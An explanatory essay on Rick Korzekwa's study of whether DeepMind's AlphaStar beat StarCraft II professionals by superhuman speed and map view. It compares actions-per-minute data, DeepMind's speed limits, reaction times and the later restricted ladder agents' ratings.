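# Rick Korzekwa's comparison of AlphaStar with human StarCraft players

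## The AlphaStar matches and four readings of them

AlphaStar is a program built by DeepMind, Google's AI company, to play the strategy video game StarCraft II. In December 2018 it beat two professional players by five games to nil each, the first time a program had beaten professionals at the game. Many people who watched the recordings thought it had won by being inhumanly fast. Rick Korzekwa, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress and its possible consequences, spent part of 2019 checking whether those viewers were right. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), he concluded that they mostly were, but that the comparison was much harder to make than he had expected.

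### The game

In a standard StarCraft II match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses for more workers, buildings, research and soldiers. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players call the management of economy, production and bases "macro", and the control of individual units, especially in combat, "micro". A bigger economy can support a bigger army, but an outnumbered player can still win a battle through better micro, for example by pulling a damaged soldier out of the fight before it dies and sending it back once the enemy is attacking another.

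Units have strengths and weaknesses against one another, roughly as in rock-paper-scissors, so the right army depends on what the opponent is building. Players see only what their own units and buildings can see. The "fog of war" hides the rest of the map, so they have to send scouts to find out what is there.

StarCraft is played in real time, and each side issues thousands of commands in a game of around ten minutes. Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Professionals reach hundreds of APM, but some of those actions are "spam", repeated or needless commands that raise the count without affecting the game.

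Each player also chooses one of three races (Terran, Zerg or Protoss). The Escapist explained that the races' workers, buildings and armies differ so much that most professionals play only one race and learn to fight against all three.

Finally, a human player sees the battlefield through a camera, a movable window that shows one part of the map at a time, next to a small overview of the whole. Anyone fighting in two places has to switch back and forth between them, selecting units with the mouse or with "control groups", which are sets of units or buildings assigned to a key. Attention is therefore scarce, and much of the skill of the game lies in deciding where to direct it.

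### The program

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the results, describes the method. The team first trained a neural network to imitate human players, using anonymised recordings released by the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment. This network alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which put it at roughly the level of a middling amateur.

The team then started a league in which copies of this network, called agents, played one another. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted each agent towards choices that had led to wins. New agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen versions of the old ones stayed in the league so that new agents had to beat earlier strategies as well as current ones. To keep the league varied, DeepMind gave the agents different aims. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have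 to win while building many units of a certain type. Early in training, the agents favoured risky all-out rushes, which later gave way to sturdier plans. The league ran for 14 days, during which a single agent could accumulate up to 200 years of play.

For the matches, DeepMind picked agents from the mixture that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit. The two professionals faced eleven agents in all, each only once, so they could not use what they had learned about an opponent in a second game.

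AlphaStar played through what DeepMind calls the raw interface instead of a screen, mouse and keyboard. It received a list of the visible units and their properties, such as location and damage, and returned commands directly as unit identifiers and coordinates. It saw the whole map at once, except for what the fog of war hid, did not have to click on a unit to learn its condition, and could not press the wrong key. But DeepMind capped how many actions it could take in a given time, and it reacted to events with some delay.

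### The matches and what followed

At Blizzard's convention on 3 November 2018, the project's co-leader Oriol Vinyals declined to have AlphaStar play a public game, saying it was still a bit early in the research. On 12 December, AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO. Wünsch is a Zerg specialist, but these games were Protoss against Protoss. He had reached Grandmaster with Protoss. (Grandmaster is the top league of the ladder, the game's online ranking system, and holds about 200 players in each region.) A week later, after further training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. MaNa is a Protoss specialist, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. All ten games took place on a single map.

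DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game, live, against a newly trained version that had to move a camera, and he won after finding a form of harassment that the program could not handle. Some viewers thought MaNa had just played badly in December. TLO replied, as Newcomb reported in Fortune (*Have Hope, Humanity*, 2019), that it is very difficult to face an opponent that plays nothing like a human and that you have never met. Human professionals usually know their opponents' habits, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the 10–0 result.

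People began arguing about the games as soon as DeepMind released the recordings. On 10 July 2019 Blizzard Entertainment announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that experimental versions of AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder against people who had opted in. These versions played all three races, saw the game through a camera-like view and had tighter limits on their speed. Korzekwa published his article on 17 September, before DeepMind had reported anything from those games. DeepMind's report appeared in *Nature* on 30 October. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described how the restricted program reached Grandmaster with every race. *Nature*'s news story of the same day, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, added that the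 program had not beaten the best player in the world and that DeepMind regarded the challenge as complete.

### Four explanations of the ten wins

In January, DeepMind credited AlphaStar's success to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and ruled out click rate, reaction time and the raw interface as the cause. DeepMind said AlphaStar had averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, partly because it had started by imitating humans. Most earlier StarCraft programs had acted many times faster than any person but still played far below professional level.

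DeepMind reported that the agents seemed to focus on one part of the map at a time even without a camera, and that they shifted between parts about as often as TLO and MaNa did. A version that did use a camera had scored almost as well on the company's internal leaderboard. Both professionals' comments fit this account. TLO said the program used strategies he had not thought of, and MaNa found its style surprisingly human.

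Some of this evidence does not fully support DeepMind's conclusion. The failure of older and faster programs shows that speed alone does not beat a professional, but AlphaStar plainly had better judgement than those programs and might still have needed its speed to win. The leaderboard rated programs against other programs, and a prototype of the camera version had just lost to MaNa. An average over a whole game can also hide a few seconds of very fast play during a battle. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note to its post acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

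The critics based their argument on those few seconds. They argued that a professional's action count includes a lot of spam, whereas AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where its commands landed exactly where it aimed them. Commenters in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong discussion, held that a brief period of superhuman control at a decisive moment can settle a game. One of them stressed that AlphaStar had managed fights that would have been on three separate screens for a human.

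The most common example was the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had an army of Stalkers, mobile shooting units that can jump a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar won by splitting its Stalkers into groups, attacking from several sides at once, and repeatedly pulling the wounded ones back. If perfect unit control lets a player win with the wrong army, scouting the opponent and building the right army matter little, and winning is poor evidence that the player can do either. MaNa gave a similar assessment soon after the broadcast. He said his games had involved few crucial decisions and attributed AlphaStar's wins to its mechanics, the players' word for execution.

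Some of the criticism concerned how DeepMind presented the matches. The blog post *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* called the program remarkable and did not really object to the match conditions, but it disputed DeepMind's suggestion that AlphaStar had played under human-like limits on speed and perception. The Escapist similarly objected to the company's statement that the games were played without restrictions. It considered it fair that AlphaStar played only Protoss, since many professionals also keep to one race, but noted that the program could also play only against Protoss, which restricted the human player.

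One commenter in the LessWrong discussion disputed the critics' case, observing that, outside one extreme battle, AlphaStar mostly clicked about as often as the human did, and that "its clicks are just better". Another replied that better clicks would still not amount to better strategy. This exchange shifts the dispute from the number of actions to their accuracy, which APM does not measure.

Korzekwa expected a quick answer. A StarCraft recording lists every command each player gave, and the game engine can replay it exactly, so in principle all the evidence was available. He began with an informal survey of friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group. Across the 20 usable responses, the factors ranked most important were AlphaStar's peak speed and its not having to move the camera, so he investigated those two.

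Korzekwa largely agreed with the critics about speed. He thought AlphaStar probably did win by being faster and more precise than people can be, but that many critics were too sure of this. A proper comparison has to separate three kinds of command: those that need care, such as picking out one enemy in a crowd; useful but undemanding ones, such as ordering a batch of new soldiers; and spam. It also has to account for mouse accuracy and the effort of moving the camera. He found these distinctions surprisingly hard to make, even with the complete record. Speed can also make up for weaker strategy to some extent, and better strategy for less speed, but nobody knew how far. A slower AlphaStar that could still win might have needed only a few more weeks of training, or it might have been very difficult to build.

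A reply to Korzekwa's article on LessWrong rejects the terms of the debate. Its writer had played StarCraft semi-professionally at Grandmaster level, coached for money, and co-authored a machine learning paper on predicting the winners of games. In his view, being good at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. A professional can find the next move in milliseconds, where a novice needs seconds, because years of practice have taught the professional what to do in familiar situations.

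He argued that players are physically able to act much faster in battle but cannot think of that many good actions in time. He pointed to MaNa, who reaches very high speeds when he is idly switching between control groups. He compared the matches to speed chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, where a human would lose badly and nobody would attribute the loss to slow hands. He expected that a program working a mouse and keyboard with human-like motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" plays. He granted that the matches had not been fair, but thought they gave a good idea of what a fair defeat would eventually look like. He added that anyone who wanted to test long-term planning should have picked a different game.

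The argument about MaNa's hands is weaker than he thought. Tapping between two keys is much easier than placing the pointer on one small moving soldier among dozens, so a player with spare capacity for tapping may have none for precise clicking. He acknowledged this when he mentioned that some moves are very risky for humans because the clicking is so hard to get right. His broader point still holds. A player who retreats a wounded unit has to notice that it is in danger, judge that it is worth saving and then click on it, and a recording shows only the click.

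### Where the explanations part

DeepMind said in January that speed did not decide the games, the critics said it did, and Korzekwa said it probably did. The former player would agree that AlphaStar won by being fast, but he sees that as playing better. A commenter on the critics' side, in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, also used the speed-chess comparison but drew a different lesson from it. The commenter wrote that AlphaStar had mastered the StarCraft equivalent of blitz chess, where time pressure hurts humans far more than computers, and proposed running the game at a tenth of its normal speed to see who was better then.

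They disagree less sharply about the view of the map. DeepMind thought it made little difference. Korzekwa, like the people he surveyed, thought it probably mattered a good deal, because AlphaStar used no actions to look around and could direct units in distant places at once, but he could not say how much. The former player considered it one more in an endless series of objections: if AlphaStar matched human action rates, people would complain about its precision, and if it were given a virtual mouse, they would complain that human eyes cannot take in a whole screen.

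The hardest disagreement is over which kind of human performance to measure the program against. Korzekwa was interested in whether AI can make better decisions than people, because everyone already knew that computers are faster and can keep track of more things. But *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between humans and game-playing programs, cites one commentator who was glad that AlphaStar exploited its advantages, arguing that the research is meant for practical problems, where nobody would want a system to hold back.

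Canaan and colleagues also draw a distinction that helps explain why the disagreement persists. They note that organisers of human contests treat differences in perception and physical ability as matters of fairness, which is why they use weight classes or ban certain drugs, but count differences in knowledge, calculation or nerve as skill. Unit control in StarCraft can be put in either category. The critics treat it as a physical ability and so see AlphaStar's advantage as unfair, while the former player treats it as calculation and sees the same advantage as skill. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

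By October 2019 DeepMind had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that StarCraft's designers had human physical limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. They added that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers, so they consulted professional players and Blizzard to set their conditions. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), a study of how players react when they learn that an opponent is superhuman, still treats high action rates as a source of accusations of unfair play. The recordings of the MaNa games show how fast each side was acting and what it was doing at the time, though no recording can settle which standard of fairness is right.

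## Whether AlphaStar won by speed

DeepMind supported its account of the matches by reporting that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), fewer than the two players it beat, MaNa (390) and TLO (678). TLO's figure is nearly useless for this comparison. In its note of 29 January 2019, DeepMind explained that he used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while a key is held down, and a key binding that shuffles units between control groups. Both raise the count with very little effort. Korzekwa mentions that, with the right computer settings, a player can make one key repeat more than 100 times a second, which is more than 6,000 APM.

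MaNa's 390 APM includes padding too, though less of it. Korzekwa padded his own count in a match against the game's built-in opponent by clicking needlessly whenever he could. He averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in a normal match earlier the same day, and the two matches went about equally well. This was a loose experiment, since he did not keep up the extra clicking during fights, but well over half of his 130 actions per minute didn't help him.

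### The second game against MaNa

Korzekwa plotted AlphaStar's and MaNa's speed through their second game in five-second steps. AlphaStar had a lower average (180 actions per minute against 270) and a lower peak (495 against 615). DeepMind's claim looks sound from the graph alone.

He then looked at what each player was doing at the peaks. MaNa reached his early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between the control groups for his workers and his main building while giving almost no orders. Korzekwa guessed that MaNa was warming up his fingers or keeping an eye on two things at once. AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It was steering its army around dangerous spots, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies, lifting some of MaNa's units off the ground to disable them, and giving a few orders at its base.

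Both of Korzekwa's averages are about a third lower than DeepMind's. His come from one game and DeepMind's from the whole series, which may explain some of the difference. They may also have counted actions differently. StarCraft II counts an order aimed at a target as two actions and the selection of units as another. AlphaStar specifies the units and the target in a single command, which can therefore register as up to three actions. Korzekwa took his numbers from Scelight, a program for analysing recordings. It ignores camera movements, and he had not checked its code for other omissions. DeepMind did not say how it counted actions. Comparing the two players within one set of figures is therefore safer than comparing a figure from one set with a figure from the other. It is also safer not to compare either set with the readings above 1,000 APM that viewers saw on the game's own display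 during AlphaStar's battles, which Oriol Vinyals attributed to the way the game multiplies some actions.

### Fifteen professional replays

One game is weak evidence of what people can do in combat, so Korzekwa looked for the fastest humans he could find. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally quick professionals and found 51 tournament recordings that featured them. He used 15, because some were too old to open, others repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and he stopped once he seemed to have enough. For each player he noted the three highest five-second peaks, watched the recording to see whether the player was fighting at the time, and added two to four samples from combat. He measured about ten peaks per game in these 15 games and the five MaNa games.

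Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350, with occasional much higher values. Those values were hard to interpret because in every case the player was also doing things other than fighting. Serral, then one of the best players in the world, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds just after directing two battles, but about a third of those 100 actions came from holding down a key to produce a batch of soldiers. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat alone.

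AlphaStar passed 400 actions per minute (APM) in combat 14 times and 500 six times, and Korzekwa saw no wasted clicks or control-group switching in these bursts. In every win against MaNa, it reached just under 500 APM or more at least once. The lowest combat peak he found for a winning professional was 215 APM, though he may have missed a higher one in the same match. Over five seconds, these peaks amount to about 18 actions for the professional and at least 41 for AlphaStar.

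Korzekwa wrote that AlphaStar "needed" this speed to win, but the recordings show only that it played this fast in each win. It might also have won if it had played more slowly.

Korzekwa acknowledged several weaknesses in the study. A few Reddit users and friends had chosen the players. He judged by eye whether someone was mostly fighting, and he was not an expert. He borrowed the five-second window from a convention in the StarCraft community. Scelight also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which is enough, with so short a window, to count a burst of production as part of a nearby fight.

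Choosing unusually fast players at least biases the comparison against his conclusion, because it makes AlphaStar's lead look smaller. These errors probably can't explain the gap between a typical human combat peak of 200 to 350 and AlphaStar's 500, but they could explain the gap between 450 and 500. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AlphaStar is faster in battle than professionals usually are, and weaker evidence that it is faster than any human could be.

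Basing a speed cap on a player's peak actions per minute (APM) can set the human limit in the wrong place. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, an account of the matches, machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) suggested capping short bursts at 700 APM because that seemed roughly in line with MaNa's numbers. But in the game Korzekwa examined most closely, MaNa's highest numbers came from tapping between two control groups.

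### What DeepMind's limits allowed

Vinyals published the limits on AlphaStar's speed shortly after the broadcast, in answer to public questions. DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard and taken the values from statistics of human play. Its software discarded any action over the limit. The limits applied to agent actions, which are commands as DeepMind's software counted them, before the game's multipliers.

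| Window | Limit (APM) | Agent actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These rules did not require AlphaStar to spread the 50 actions evenly over the five seconds. They allowed it to issue all 50 within one second, at a momentary rate of 3,000 APM, and then wait for four. It probably could not go that fast, because its network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action. If it computed them one after another, it could issue about 20 a second, which is still 1,200 APM, for two and a half seconds. It could also hold 600 APM for ten seconds before the 15-second limit forced it to stop for five.

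The longer windows let AlphaStar save actions during quiet stretches for the next fight. Korzekwa thought it did hold back a large share of its allowance for critical moments. This is how it could act more slowly than MaNa on average and still be faster in those moments.

AlphaStar's action limits were based on human statistics, but that did not make them human-like. The five-second limit of 600 actions per minute is close to what the professionals in Korzekwa's comparison reached outside combat, allowing for the different ways of counting actions. But people reach that rate by repeating easy commands, whereas AlphaStar could use it to direct a battle.

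### Did imitation force a loose limit?

Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic whose analysis Boing Boing summarised, suggested that AlphaStar's limits were generous because it had learned to make needless clicks. It had first learned by imitating people, who make many such clicks, and he supposed that it could not unlearn the habit. Under a strict limit, these clicks would have used up most of its allowance, so in his account DeepMind had to raise the limit, and AlphaStar then found strategies that depended on superhuman bursts of speed. Pietikäinen suspected that DeepMind had wanted a more human-like limit but could not make it work.

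Vinyals confirmed the first step, saying that imitation often made the agents "spammy". For example, they repeated move orders to units already on their way. He said their effective actions per minute (EPM, the count after removing redundant commands) were substantially lower than their APM. Korzekwa found no spam in AlphaStar's combat peaks, but he was describing a few seconds of fighting, and Vinyals the agents' play in general. They can both be right if AlphaStar wasted actions mostly when little was at stake. DeepMind conceded in its clarification that AlphaStar had fast bursts of effective actions, which is consistent with this explanation.

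If so, spam that uses up the allowance makes a player less dangerous. For Pietikäinen's account to be right, the habit must have made a loose limit necessary early in training and then largely disappeared from combat. That could have happened, but neither Vinyals's remarks nor the recordings show that DeepMind tried a stricter limit before December and gave it up.

EPM is also an imperfect measure of effective actions. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an entry in a StarCraft encyclopedia written by players, calls it a "strong assumption" that some commands are redundant. Repeating an order can make sense when the connection is lagging, because the order is then less likely to get lost. Some tactics also need constant small movements, which the formula counts as effective, so a player's choice of tactics affects the ratio of EPM to APM.

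### Reaction time

DeepMind also ruled out faster reactions as the cause of the wins because AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. Korzekwa barely discussed this argument. According to David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, the delay came from AlphaStar looking at the game about every 250 milliseconds, its network taking about 50 to choose an action, and communication with the game taking another 50.

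The 250-millisecond average was partly under AlphaStar's control. With each action, the network also set how long to wait before its next observation. It could wait a long time while its workers gathered resources and observe much more often in a fight. A program that responds in 100 milliseconds during battles and in one second elsewhere can have an unremarkable average. Viewers who studied DeepMind's chart of the delays thought the shortest were well under 100 milliseconds.

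Silver also counted the whole interval between two looks as delay, although an event can happen at any point in that interval. If AlphaStar had looked at regular intervals, the average wait would have been half of the 250 milliseconds, for a total delay of about 225. Its intervals were irregular, which makes the average wait longer because more events fall into the long gaps. The true figure depends on how the intervals varied during combat, but DeepMind gave no separate figure for combat and no reaction time for TLO or MaNa to compare with.

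DeepMind had handled this better in a different game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base. In a tournament with 40 people, the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to fire at an opponent who had just come into view, compared with 559 milliseconds for the people. The agents hit with 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for the people.

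People could have argued over those numbers as they did over AlphaStar's bursts, but the researchers then handicapped the agents. When they reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, without letting them retrain, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. Slowing the agents' average response to as much as 375 milliseconds did not change how often they won, but at 448 milliseconds their win rate fell to 85%.

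In *Capture the Flag*, a later post on the same project, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe training agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents. The agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so better reflexes probably don't explain their wins.

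These results do not carry over to StarCraft. A Quake player steers one character, whereas a StarCraft player may have dozens of soldiers to save or lose in the same few seconds, so speed has more chances to help. The human participants had experience with such games, but that is a much lower standard than MaNa's level. They also had a sharper picture and finer controls than the agents. Jaderberg and colleagues thought that equal conditions for people and programs would probably remain very hard to achieve in any action game, but they did change one advantage at a time and measure the effect on the win rate. DeepMind reported no such test of the December agents against professionals.

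### Was the speed necessary?

Speed alone was certainly not enough. According to DeepMind, most older programs sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute. Yet *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's research tools for the game, reported that even amateurs could defeat the best programs then available. Two years later, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that no earlier program had beaten even high-level casual players, although the most successful ones had superhuman speed or saw the whole map at once.

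AlphaStar's early version also suggests that league training added more than precise control. Before that training, the network had only learned to imitate humans. It could give orders as precisely as the later agents, but it played like an average amateur.

We can't tell from this whether AlphaStar could have won without its bursts of rapid actions. The best test would have been to run the same agents against MaNa with lower limits on their action rate.

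MaNa thought unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game and said AlphaStar had come out ahead in every game in which the two sides had similar numbers of units. He thought its worst trait was its tendency to stay with basic units instead of moving on to more advanced ones. His comments give the critics some indirect support, since AlphaStar was winning even fights, often with simpler armies. But to get to an even fight, it had to keep pace with a leading professional's economy and production, which takes a good deal of skill unrelated to bursts of speed.

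Irpan suspected that AlphaStar's existing strategies would work less well under tighter limits, but that the training process would find others that worked if given enough time. He gave a somewhat over 50% chance that AlphaStar would be very strong within a year, even with bursts limited to 700 APM. On this view, AlphaStar needed its speed to play the way it did in December, but not to beat professionals in general.

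The agents that played MaNa probably relied on speed in battle, as Korzekwa concluded, and a slower program would likely have had to learn to win differently. There is less evidence about the games against TLO because Korzekwa's study did not include them. TLO was also playing a race he didn't usually play, so AlphaStar may have had a larger margin to spare.

### Hands, thinking and precision

Actions per minute (APM) counts only finished commands, so it can't separate hand speed from thinking speed. The professionals in Korzekwa's comparison dropped from 550–600 APM outside combat to 200–350 during it. Harder decisions would cause such a drop, but so would smaller targets. AlphaStar didn't have to aim a mouse, so its APM reflects how quickly it could choose actions, up to the limit DeepMind set. A former semi-professional who replied to Korzekwa thought that quick thinking is the skill StarCraft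 tests. Someone with that view can accept all of these numbers and still say that AlphaStar was simply better.

Slowing the game down, as one commenter proposed, would not separate the effects of quick decisions from those of accurate aim, because people would have more time both to think and to aim. It would test strategy with less pressure on both. The Capture the Flag experiments came closer to separating them because the researchers could reduce the agents' accuracy without slowing their decisions.

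APM also doesn't measure precision, and AlphaStar could not miss because it had no pointer to aim. DeepMind acknowledged in January that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise", and Vinyals and colleagues later wrote that agent and human actions are hard to compare because a computer can carry out different actions precisely from one step to the next. AlphaStar could therefore have controlled an army better than a human with the same APM, and Korzekwa's comparison probably understates its physical advantage.

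Nobody has measured how much of AlphaStar's advantage came from its accuracy. The Quake figures give an idea of how much accuracy can matter. The agents hit with 80% of their shots and humans with 48%, so the agents landed about five hits for every three by a human taking the same number of shots. StarCraft replays do not record which clicks missed their intended target, so Korzekwa could not have calculated a similar figure from them. Some viewers suggested adding random errors to AlphaStar's clicks, with larger errors for faster clicks, because people also lose accuracy when they hurry. DeepMind instead limited the number of actions, which leaves each remaining action as accurate as before.

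## The camera and the more restricted AlphaStar

AlphaStar's other advantage in December was its view of the whole map. Korzekwa pointed out that AlphaStar therefore didn't need the actions people use to look around, and could more easily direct units in several places at once, as it did in its five wins against MaNa. Counts of actions per minute (APM) leave out camera movements, so they understate how much MaNa had to do compared with AlphaStar.

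DeepMind thought AlphaStar's wider view mattered little, partly because AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about as often as the professionals did, roughly 30 times a minute. But a program first trained to imitate people would probably pick up this habit whether or not it was useful. AlphaStar could also switch without moving a camera or losing sight of the previous spot, which the professionals could not do.

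The other reason was that DeepMind compared the two interfaces directly. After the December matches, it trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the raw interface and one with a camera. The camera agent came close to the other and passed 7,000 on an internal estimate of Match Making Rating (MMR), the ladder's skill rating, which is similar to Elo in chess. This is better evidence, but the estimate came from games between programs. When DeepMind later tested AlphaStar on the ladder, its best agent reached only 6,275 after much longer training. That agent also had a tighter speed limit, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the internal estimates were probably too high for predicting results against people.

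### MaNa's live win

On 24 January 2019, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera and that DeepMind had trained for seven days. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, he scouted carefully and overpowered its massed Stalkers with Immortals. In his fourth December game, AlphaStar's Stalkers had beaten his Immortals by attacking from several sides at once, which is much harder with a camera.

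Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss: the agent could not handle the extra work of moving a camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had flaws that a skilled player would find within a few games. He suspected that the first two were mainly responsible. The agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. It also had to remember what was happening off screen. It had trained for about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, and about as long as those that beat TLO. Korzekwa worked out from DeepMind's chart of the league that the agents TLO faced had lost 94% of their training games against the agents MaNa faced.

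The short training is hard to reconcile with the agent's estimated rating, which was also above 7,000. If training was the problem, it did not show in games between programs. Korzekwa also left open the possibility that the December agents were just as vulnerable to MaNa's harassment. League agents learn to handle only the tactics that other agents try, and he could not tell whether any of them had tried this one.

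One game is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The January agent differed from the December ones in both its view and its training, and MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times. Luck matters too, since a program that beats him in 80% of games will still lose the other 20%. DeepMind could have learned more by having MaNa play several games against each of the two new agents, one with a camera and one without, but it reported no such test.

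### The suspected ladder games

After AlphaStar began playing anonymously on the European ladder, people who thought they had played against it posted recordings. Korzekwa looked at some of them, though less closely than he had studied the December games. One came from Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the league below Grandmaster, who won his game. His opponent did strange things, such as flying workers into his base to attack his units. It also used no control groups, which Korzekwa had never heard of anyone doing at a high level. Other players' recordings showed the same thing. AlphaStar didn't need control groups because it could specify any set of its units directly in a command.

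The suspected agents were much slower than the December ones. Korzekwa saw no peak above 380 APM, and the highest peaks occurred outside combat. The agents also made mistakes that strong players almost never make, such as walling themselves into their own bases, crowding their soldiers into dangerous bottlenecks and sticking with failing tactics. Even so, the suspected accounts at first won about 90–95% of their games, and Korzekwa estimated that they won most of their games against Grandmasters. He judged the agents capable but not superhuman, and did not think their ratings would make them favourites in a rematch with TLO.

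These recordings probably exaggerate how odd AlphaStar was, since people recognised it by its odd behaviour. They may also mix stronger and weaker versions. Vinyals and colleagues later reported that DeepMind had tested three versions: one trained only by imitation, one after 27 days in the league, and the final one after 44 days.

### How much slower it was

Korzekwa was right that DeepMind had cut the speed limit sharply. The December agents could take up to 50 agent actions in five seconds, and the final ones could take up to 22. DeepMind explained that camera movements also counted toward the new limit.

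Twenty-two agent actions in five seconds is 264 a minute. If each counted as one action in the game, AlphaStar's maximum would fall within the 200 to 350 APM that Korzekwa found typical of professionals at their peaks in combat. If each counted as three, the most possible, the maximum would be 792 APM, far above that range. The true figure is between the two and depends on which commands AlphaStar was giving.

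Vinyals and colleagues published the speeds that the game recorded for the final agents and for people in the ladder games. The "99.9%" columns in the table give the speed that a player stayed below 99.9% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar 99.9% | Human 99.9% | AlphaStar maximum | Human maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 | 755 | 890 |
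| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar was slower on every measure, and Vinyals and colleagues emphasised its lower peaks. But the human peaks are a poor standard, for the same reason as in the December games. Nobody presses 70 separate keys a second, so the Zerg player who reached 4,199 APM was almost certainly holding a key down. AlphaStar's Zerg maximum of 1,192 APM is higher than its limit of 22 actions would allow, even if each action were counted three times. The limit ignored duplicate actions, and AlphaStar could repeat a command, so this peak probably came from ordering units in batches too.

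Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes redundant commands. Liu (2021) built a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar and then analysed the published recordings in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*. In the final Protoss agent's games, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than its opponents (200 APM against 247) but more effective actions (182 EPM against 154). At one moment in one game, the human was at 461 APM but only 48 EPM, while AlphaStar was at 221 on both measures.

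Liu also calculated that AlphaStar issued 58% more effective commands than its opponents once camera movements were removed. That figure is doubtful because the game's APM already excludes camera movements, so EPM should too, and Liu seems to have subtracted them twice. The simpler comparison puts AlphaStar about 18% ahead. This is a real advantage, but these were ladder opponents, and most were not professionals of MaNa's standard.

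AlphaStar also reacted more slowly than before. Its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it observed the game, and it waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. Adding these together, as DeepMind did for the December agents, gives 480 milliseconds, up from 350. AlphaStar still chose when to look next, so it could have looked more often during fights.

### How good it was

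The final agents earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. On average, they rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. That still left about 180 players above them, though Scientific American wrote that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans".

A rating can be turned into a chance of winning. Vinyals and colleagues used a formula based on Blizzard's own model:

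win probability = Φ(rating difference / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player who is 568 points ahead has about an 84% chance.

To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's last 200 matches and got a rating of 6,334. The Protoss agent was rated 59 points lower. Φ(−59/568) is about 0.46, so it would be expected to win 46% of its games against him. The same calculation gives 31% for the Terran agent and 19% for the Zerg agent. Korzekwa's guess about a rematch was therefore right, although a match against the Protoss agent would have been nearly even.

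These percentages are rough. Each final agent played only 30 rated games, so its rating has a standard error of at least 130 points under this formula. The Protoss agent's chance of beating TLO could plausibly be from about 30% to over 60%. The formula also ignores race, although a player may be much better against one race than another. TLO played Protoss, his weaker race, in December, so his general rating is a poor guide to how those games should have gone.

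Repeated play is a bigger problem. Ladder opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar over many games. A professional preparing for a long series would probably do better against it than the ratings suggest.

### DeepMind's tests of the camera and the speed limit

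Vinyals and colleagues also tested the camera and the speed limit separately, unlike in the matches with MaNa. For the camera, they compared agents that had learned to imitate people but had not yet trained in the league. Those with a camera won less often against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent than those without. In January, DeepMind had found almost no difference between two league-trained agents, one with a camera and one without. These results are compatible, because league training may teach an agent to use a camera well. But the Elite opponent plays like a middling amateur, so it is a poor test of whether an agent can keep track of three attacks by MaNa at once.

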